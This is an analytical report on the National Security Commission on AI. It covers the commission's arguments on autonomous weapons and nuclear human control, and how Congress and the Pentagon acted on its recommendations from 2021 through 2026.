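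In January, Work claimed only a duty to investigate, which is fairly persuasive as a case for research. By March, he was telling Congress that AI-enabled systems "can make targeting more discriminant and precise" and so reduce civilian casualties, but he cited no test results.

The argument also supports autonomy less than it seems to. Software that is good at recognizing targets could warn a soldier who was about to fire at the wrong one, and leave the decision to the soldier. That would provide much of the humanitarian benefit without a weapon that attacks on its own. To justify autonomy itself, Work needs the commission's other argument, that human operators could not keep up with drone swarms or missile attacks unaided. This is a good reason for automatic defenses against missiles, but a weaker one for weapons that search for people.

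The commissioners argued that once a person had authorized an attack on a target or a group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps without human approval for each one, and people would still be accountable. How often a person should step in would depend on the uncertainty, the threat and the time available. A weapon operating for a long period in a city might need frequent authorization, while one under the sea might need little.

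They warned that a blanket rule could lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, causing more harm to civilians. That seems doubtful, because a guided missile can precisely hit a target that a person has chosen, so a rule about who chooses targets need not lead anyone to use unguided bombs.

### Why the commission opposed a ban

The commissioners gave three main reasons for opposing a global treaty. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. No one could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons. And a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law, since promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". A ban might also divide the United States from any allies that signed.

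The verification argument is the best of these, because two weapons can look identical and differ only in their software, which their owner can change after the inspectors leave. Defining the weapons is a less serious problem than the commissioners suggested, because the Pentagon's policy already had a working definition, which it used to decide which weapons needed special approval.

The commissioners were open to narrower agreements. They wanted research into ways to verify limits on AI weapons, such as tamper-proof records of a weapon's actions that inspectors could spot-check. They also suggested an agreement with Russia and China, modeled on a 1972 accord about incidents at sea, on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet. Another idea was to build "automated escalation tripwires" into weapons so that a conflict could not escalate in certain ways without human intervention.

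### Reliability, accountability and arms racing

The commission's own report contains some of the best evidence against its confidence in the reliability of autonomous weapons. In the chapter on weapons, the commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. In the chapter on confidence in AI, they wrote that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, that those limits are hard to predict, and that traditional testing cannot provide the necessary assurance. They called for "an entirely new type" of testing.

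The commissioners sensibly proposed that the Pentagon test systems continuously, including after changes, and build new physical and virtual test ranges. They asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to supply measures of performance and keep them up to date. They also wanted systems that monitor themselves for errors, and ways for staff to report irresponsible development. But a review can only be as good as the test results the reviewers have. This weakens a reply the commissioners could make, that the procedures they praised were the legal reviews and senior approvals, and that better tests would inform these.

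The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations that wants a treaty, holds that human control is necessary both to judge whether an attack is proportionate and to assign blame for war crimes. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, had already responded to Work in August 2019 (Breaking Defense, 2019). She said that he misunderstood the campaign, which was seeking a legal requirement for meaningful human control over the use of force, and that American policy commitments were no substitute for international law. Breaking Defense noted that none of the 29 governments then supporting a ban was a major military power.

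The commission's answer, that the commander remains accountable, works when the weapon does what the commander intended. In a note, the commissioners called the commander "clearly accountable" for a well-tested system that carries out the intent correctly. Accountability is harder to assign when the weapon does something else. Work told the March hearing that investigators can trace an accident through the code of an older, rule-based system, but that nobody may be able to establish why a machine-learning system acted as it did. The commissioners said states must test weapons properly and establish individual responsibility, but they did not explain who would answer for an unforeseen failure in a weapon that had passed its tests.

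In January 2021, Wareham objected that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". After the final report came out, Noel Sharkey, a spokesperson for the campaign, called it "shocking and frightening" and warned that it could spread weapons that decide whom to kill, according to *Commission urges Biden to adopt AI powered weapons to face China threat*. The commissioners took part of this worry seriously. A member from Microsoft warned at the January meeting that pressure to build fast-reacting machines could escalate conflicts, and the final report says that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight.

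The commissioners expected this mainly of Russia and China, which had published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's rules. But they also set a deadline of 2025 and told Pentagon leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technology, which are the same pressures a race creates. Their best reply is that American restraint would not stop anyone else. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to seek limits that bind both sides, and the commissioners gave much less detail about such limits than about fielding AI.

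Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* reversed Work's phrase, suggesting that there may instead be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly. This limit would still allow missile defenses and would apply where misidentifying a target matters most. It would also at least partly address Work's concern for civilians, since he could still pursue better target recognition as an aid to human decisions. The commission's objections about verification would remain.

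### The assurance to Ro Khanna

At the March hearing Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked what it would mean to keep human judgment and control over defense decisions. Work cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. By his account, it requires such weapons to "maintain appropriate human judgment over the use of force", and he added "period, end of story". He also cited the department's manual on the law of war, which does not allow anyone to transfer responsibility to a machine. He concluded that a human would always make decisions over human life.

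The directive does not promise that. The version in force at the time, first issued in 2012, required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work's version dropped "levels", the word that allows the amount of human judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive's phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive also required senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, a process that would have little point if the policy ruled out weapons that select their own targets.

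Some weapons already in service work this way. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile defense among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. With such systems, human judgment can mean switching the system on and setting its limits. These three mainly defend against missiles and aircraft, so they are not evidence that the Pentagon lets machines hunt people.

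Work could defend his answer on those terms, because a human decides to activate the weapon, knowing what it may attack. Gilman Louie, speaking right after him, described the policy more accurately in saying that commanders would be held accountable for deploying such weapons. But Khanna had asked about decisions made by algorithms, and an ordinary listener would have taken Work to mean that a person would choose each human target. The manual does not resolve this discrepancy, because a commander can be responsible for a death without having decided on it individually.

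The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. It kept the language about appropriate levels of human judgment and still did not require a human decision for each attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update. The definitions matter more now that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials were working to near-term deadlines for it.

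### Human control of nuclear weapons

The commissioners did want a firm rule for nuclear weapons. They recommended that the United States publicly declare that only humans may authorize nuclear use, include this in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia, China and other nuclear states to make the same commitment. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. The rule would confirm existing American policy, under which only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

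Work told Khanna that machines should never have the authority to order "a preemptive nuclear strike". Taken alone, this is narrower than the commission's rule, which also covers retaliation. The difference matters because the best-known example of nuclear automation, the "dead hand" system that Russia reportedly installed, was meant to retaliate after an attack. But Work then said that nuclear use in general should be "off the table" for machines, so he probably meant the broader rule.

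The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises might help anyway, because a country that believes its rivals are keeping humans in charge has less reason to automate its own forces. This is hard to reconcile with their case against a weapons treaty, where they treated the lack of verification and the likely bad faith of Russia and China as reasons not to try. The best explanation is that a ban on autonomous weapons, unlike the nuclear pledge, would have required the United States to give up something it wanted.

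The Biden administration adopted the American half of the proposal. In the *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The commissioners had noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks hesitated to say China would make such a commitment, but in November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. This was close to what the commission had asked of China, though it included no way to verify compliance and did not involve Russia.

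Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Both phrasings cover far more than nuclear weapons, but they are vaguer than the 2024 statement. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is "involved" in what it does, so even if Bessent's agreement were written down, it might permit everything Directive 3000.09 permits.

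## What later defense acts and the Pentagon did with the proposals, 2021 to 2026

The commission's final report included draft bills for Congress to copy and draft executive orders for the White House, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (WIRED, 2021). At the March 2021 hearing, Langevin counted more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them within his committee's jurisdiction, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. The commission had about six months left. Its executive director, Bajraktari, said the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defense act, Defense Daily reported.

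### The defense act for fiscal 2022

Langevin and Stefanik again offered amendments based on the commission's recommendations, and the House Armed Services Committee adopted all 11 by voice vote, according to Langevin's announcement on Vote Smart, *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. President Joe Biden signed the final act on December 27, 2021. The table lists the provisions closest to the commission's concerns, as described in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022).

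| Section | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 226 | The Pentagon must set objectives for using AI within 180 days, and performance measures for meeting them |
| 227 | The JAIC must change its shared development platform so that Pentagon offices can contract more easily with leading AI companies |
| 228 | Senior officers and civilian leaders must receive training in emerging technology, starting within two years |
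| 232 | The Pentagon must report within 270 days on whether to try out shared collections of unclassified training data |
| 247 | The Pentagon must respond to each of the commission's recommendations about it |
| 1118 | The government's personnel office must create or update job categories for software and data specialists within 270 days |
| 1531 | A working group must plan modern infrastructure for developing and testing AI |

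Section 226 bears most directly on the goal of being AI-ready by 2025. It probably came from the commission, since Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* listed readiness goals among the Langevin and Stefanik amendments. The commissioners had wanted the Pentagon to set its performance goals by the end of 2021, but Biden signed the act four days before then, and it gave the department until late June 2022. Congress also let the Pentagon choose the objectives it would measure itself against.

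The timetable for training leaders was even slower. Section 228 made the courses mandatory for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives only after five years, in December 2026. Work had called leadership from the top the most important requirement for meeting the 2025 goal, but Congress gave those leaders until a year after that deadline to take the courses.

Most of the other provisions ordered plans and studies, as in the previous year's act, but Section 227 changed how the Pentagon buys AI. It also revived the complaint about commissioners' commercial interests. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told WIRED that the commission was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose proposals could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Bajraktari replied, correctly, that most of the 15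 commissioners came from outside the industry, but that does not settle whether the proposals favored the companies that were represented.

In the fall of 2021, Congress was considering two proposals that would have constrained the use of AI. One would have made each national security agency and military service appoint a senior official to work full-time on responsible AI. The other would have required formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from any AI system involving people in the United States or American citizens abroad. Neither is among the provisions that Stanford HAI identified in the final act. If Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, was right that the commission's recommendations already leaned heavily toward deploying AI, Congress made the imbalance worse by leaving these proposals out.

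Section 1004 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* was the act's most ambitious attempt to change how the Pentagon spends money. It created a separate commission of 14 civilian experts to review the department's budgeting. The AI commission had complained that good projects ended because no program existed to pay for them, which is partly a budgeting problem. But complaints about Pentagon budgeting are decades older than the AI commission, so the review is weak evidence of the AI commission's influence.

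Congress also did more to put the budgeting commission's recommendations into effect. The commission made 28 recommendations in March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations*. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress gave the secretary of defense 60 days to set up a team to carry them out, according to *Establishment of Cross-Functional Team to Oversee Implementation of Recommendations*.

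Congress required the Pentagon only to respond to the AI commission's recommendations. Under section 247, the secretary of defense had to state whether the Pentagon would carry out each one, and give either a timeline and the resources needed or a justification for refusing. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, in ETO AGORA, required annual reports and briefings to the defense committees for two years. It did not require the Pentagon to publish them, and the reporting requirement ended in December 2023.

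### The acts that followed

The AI provisions in the fiscal 2023 defense act covered civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022). In one part, the Advancing American AI Act, Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI when writing guidance for federal agencies. This is one of the clearer cases of influence because the law names the commission, but the budget office only had to consider the practices, not adopt them.

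Donald Trump signed the latest defense act, for fiscal 2026, on December 18, 2025. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls it the most comprehensive defense act on AI so far. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Others require the Pentagon to write standards and policies for its own use of AI.

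One of these is an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will make policy on evaluating advanced AI. It resembles the steering committee that Work had sought, except that Congress made this one mandatory. The resemblance does not prove that the commission influenced Congress. By 2025, four years after the commission closed, AI had advanced so far that Congress might have wanted such a body anyway.

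The fiscal 2027 bill has not yet become law. The Senate committee has sent its version, *S. 4784*, to the full chamber.

### How many recommendations were adopted

The commission counted more provisions in the fiscal 2021 act than Langevin's 13, most of which he said concerned the AI workforce. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) that the number was 19, and Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, reported "over 19". None of these accounts explains how the commission counted. The Batch also wrote, citing WIRED, that Congress had put the recommendations into more than 190 laws in 2021, but the WIRED article does not contain that number, which is almost certainly a mistake.

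All of these figures predate the fiscal 2022 act, so they don't show what became of the final report's recommendations. Nobody seems to have published a full tally of those. The results of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law, are better documented. Its former staff continued the work at a think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), and publish a yearly assessment of every recommendation.

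Even with such a tracker, the answer depends on what counts as adoption. In FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), the cyber commission's former staff and their colleagues say three-quarters of the commission's recommendations have been implemented. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma 2025) lists about 35 percent of the original 82 as fully implemented and another 34 percent as close. The AI commission's count of 19 could also change with the definition used.

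FDD also cites research by Jordan Tama, a foreign policy scholar who studied 51 national security commissions. Commissions that were not prompted by a crisis generally had about 31 percent of their recommendations fully adopted. The AI commission belongs in that group, so a modest result would be normal. Four of the cyber commissioners, including Langevin, were sitting members of Congress, an advantage that the cyber commission's staff considered decisive. The AI commission had no sitting members, so Work and Schmidt could draft a clause but needed a member of Congress to introduce it.

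### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The commissioners had wanted the JAIC to report to the top of the Pentagon, and Congress required this for two years. In 2022 the department merged the JAIC with its chief data officer's staff, its software team and its main data analytics program to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head also reported to the deputy secretary. The merger was a reasonable continuation of what Work had asked for, since it put data and applications under one official.

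In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ended the reporting line by putting the office under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The two-year requirement that would have prevented this had expired. The undersecretary is in charge of research, which Work had wanted the JAIC to leave to others.

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office that fall. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that existing programs would continue and that the new term did not change any AI regulation. But the office's website had stopped naming anyone except its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's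 main AI software for command and battlefield awareness.

That system grew out of Work's Project Maven. Military use of it rose sharply in 2026, and Pentagon leaders have ordered that it become a formal program with regular funding. The commissioners had complained in 2019 that AI projects rarely reached that stage. Maven is therefore the best example of the change Work wanted, although it began before the commission existed. The secrecy about Maven's leadership is a bad sign for accountability, which Work and his colleagues had treated as a condition of using AI in war.

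### The research resource

Congress had approved a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource, but not the pilot that the commissioners also wanted. The task force reported in January 2023 and estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the $25 million the commissioners had requested for the pilot's first year.

The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, under an executive order from Biden. It gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia contribute some of these. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organization to run the resource long term.

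The commission deserves much of the credit because it proposed both the task force and the pilot. But Work had wanted the resource to narrow the gap between industry and universities, and the pilot relies partly on companies' donations, so it narrows that gap only as far as those companies choose.

### The academy and the reserve

At the March 2021 hearing, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Oversight subcommittee, said he would co-sponsor Lori Trahan's bill to create the Digital Service Academy. No such academy has opened. On the seven-year timeline that Stefanik mentioned, an academy founded in 2021 would have graduated its first class in 2028.

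The fiscal 2022 act formally established the United States Naval Community College, which offers courses in AI, data science and software engineering. The college serves sailors and Marines, so it meets part of the need for training but does not bring civilian graduates into government.

Congress has not created the civilian reserve corps either. The Pentagon has since tried a different approach, a "War Force" of young technologists who sign up for two years, which Tucker (2026) reported on in June in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*. A two-year program is much quicker to start than a university, but people leave just as they have learned how the department works. The academy's five years of required service would have reduced this problem.

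### The White House council

Congress has not created the technology council that the commissioners wanted the vice president to lead. The National AI Initiative Act did not put the vice president in charge of technology policy.

In October 2026, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the White House "AI czar" and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump describing the force's job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. The appointment gives AI a senior advocate in the White House, which the commissioners wanted. However, they had meant the council to settle priorities among departments and across several technologies, while the force manages relations with outsiders. The next president could also easily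 abolish the force, since it was created by a presidential announcement.

### Work's verdict and the 2025 deadline

When the commission announced that it was closing in September 2021, Work said only that the commissioners hoped government, industry and universities would "continue this important conversation". The following month he joined the board of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor that Schmidt founded and Bajraktari ran.

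Work was more forthcoming in a January 2022 interview with SparkCognition Government Systems, which sold AI to the Pentagon and had him on its board. In the first part, *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work* (2022), he said the United States and China were close to parity in AI and warned that America would probably be unable to keep up if it did not have "the building blocks" in place by 2025.

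In SparkCognition Government Systems' *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work (Part Two)* (2022), Work said that by the Pentagon's standards the previous three years had been "moving at the speed of light", but that "they're not there yet". He pointed to new offices for working with technology companies and to contracts that could take as little as 60 days. These are real improvements, and they answer a complaint the commission made in 2019. They also helped companies like the one interviewing him, so they are the ones he had most reason to notice. He was speaking less than a year after the final report, before the JAIC closed and before the outcome of the 2025 goal could be known.

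Work had expected the services to reach the 2025 goal by identifying the coders they already had. But in December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not yet defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could hardly tell whether that workforce was large enough or well trained.

The GAO returned to the subject in October 2026, this time examining responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials attributed this to other priorities, such as guidance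 for generative AI.

That excuse has some merit, since the Pentagon wrote its plan before generative AI came into wide use. The audit also does not measure the computing infrastructure that was central to the commission's definition of readiness, so it does not prove by itself that the department missed the whole goal. But Work had said in the 2022 interview that responsible AI had to be "baked in from the beginning", and the Pentagon was clearly late on that part of the goal. The commissioners had wanted the foundations in place before widespread use. By 2026 the military was rapidly expanding its use of Maven while most of the posts for overseeing responsible AI were empty.
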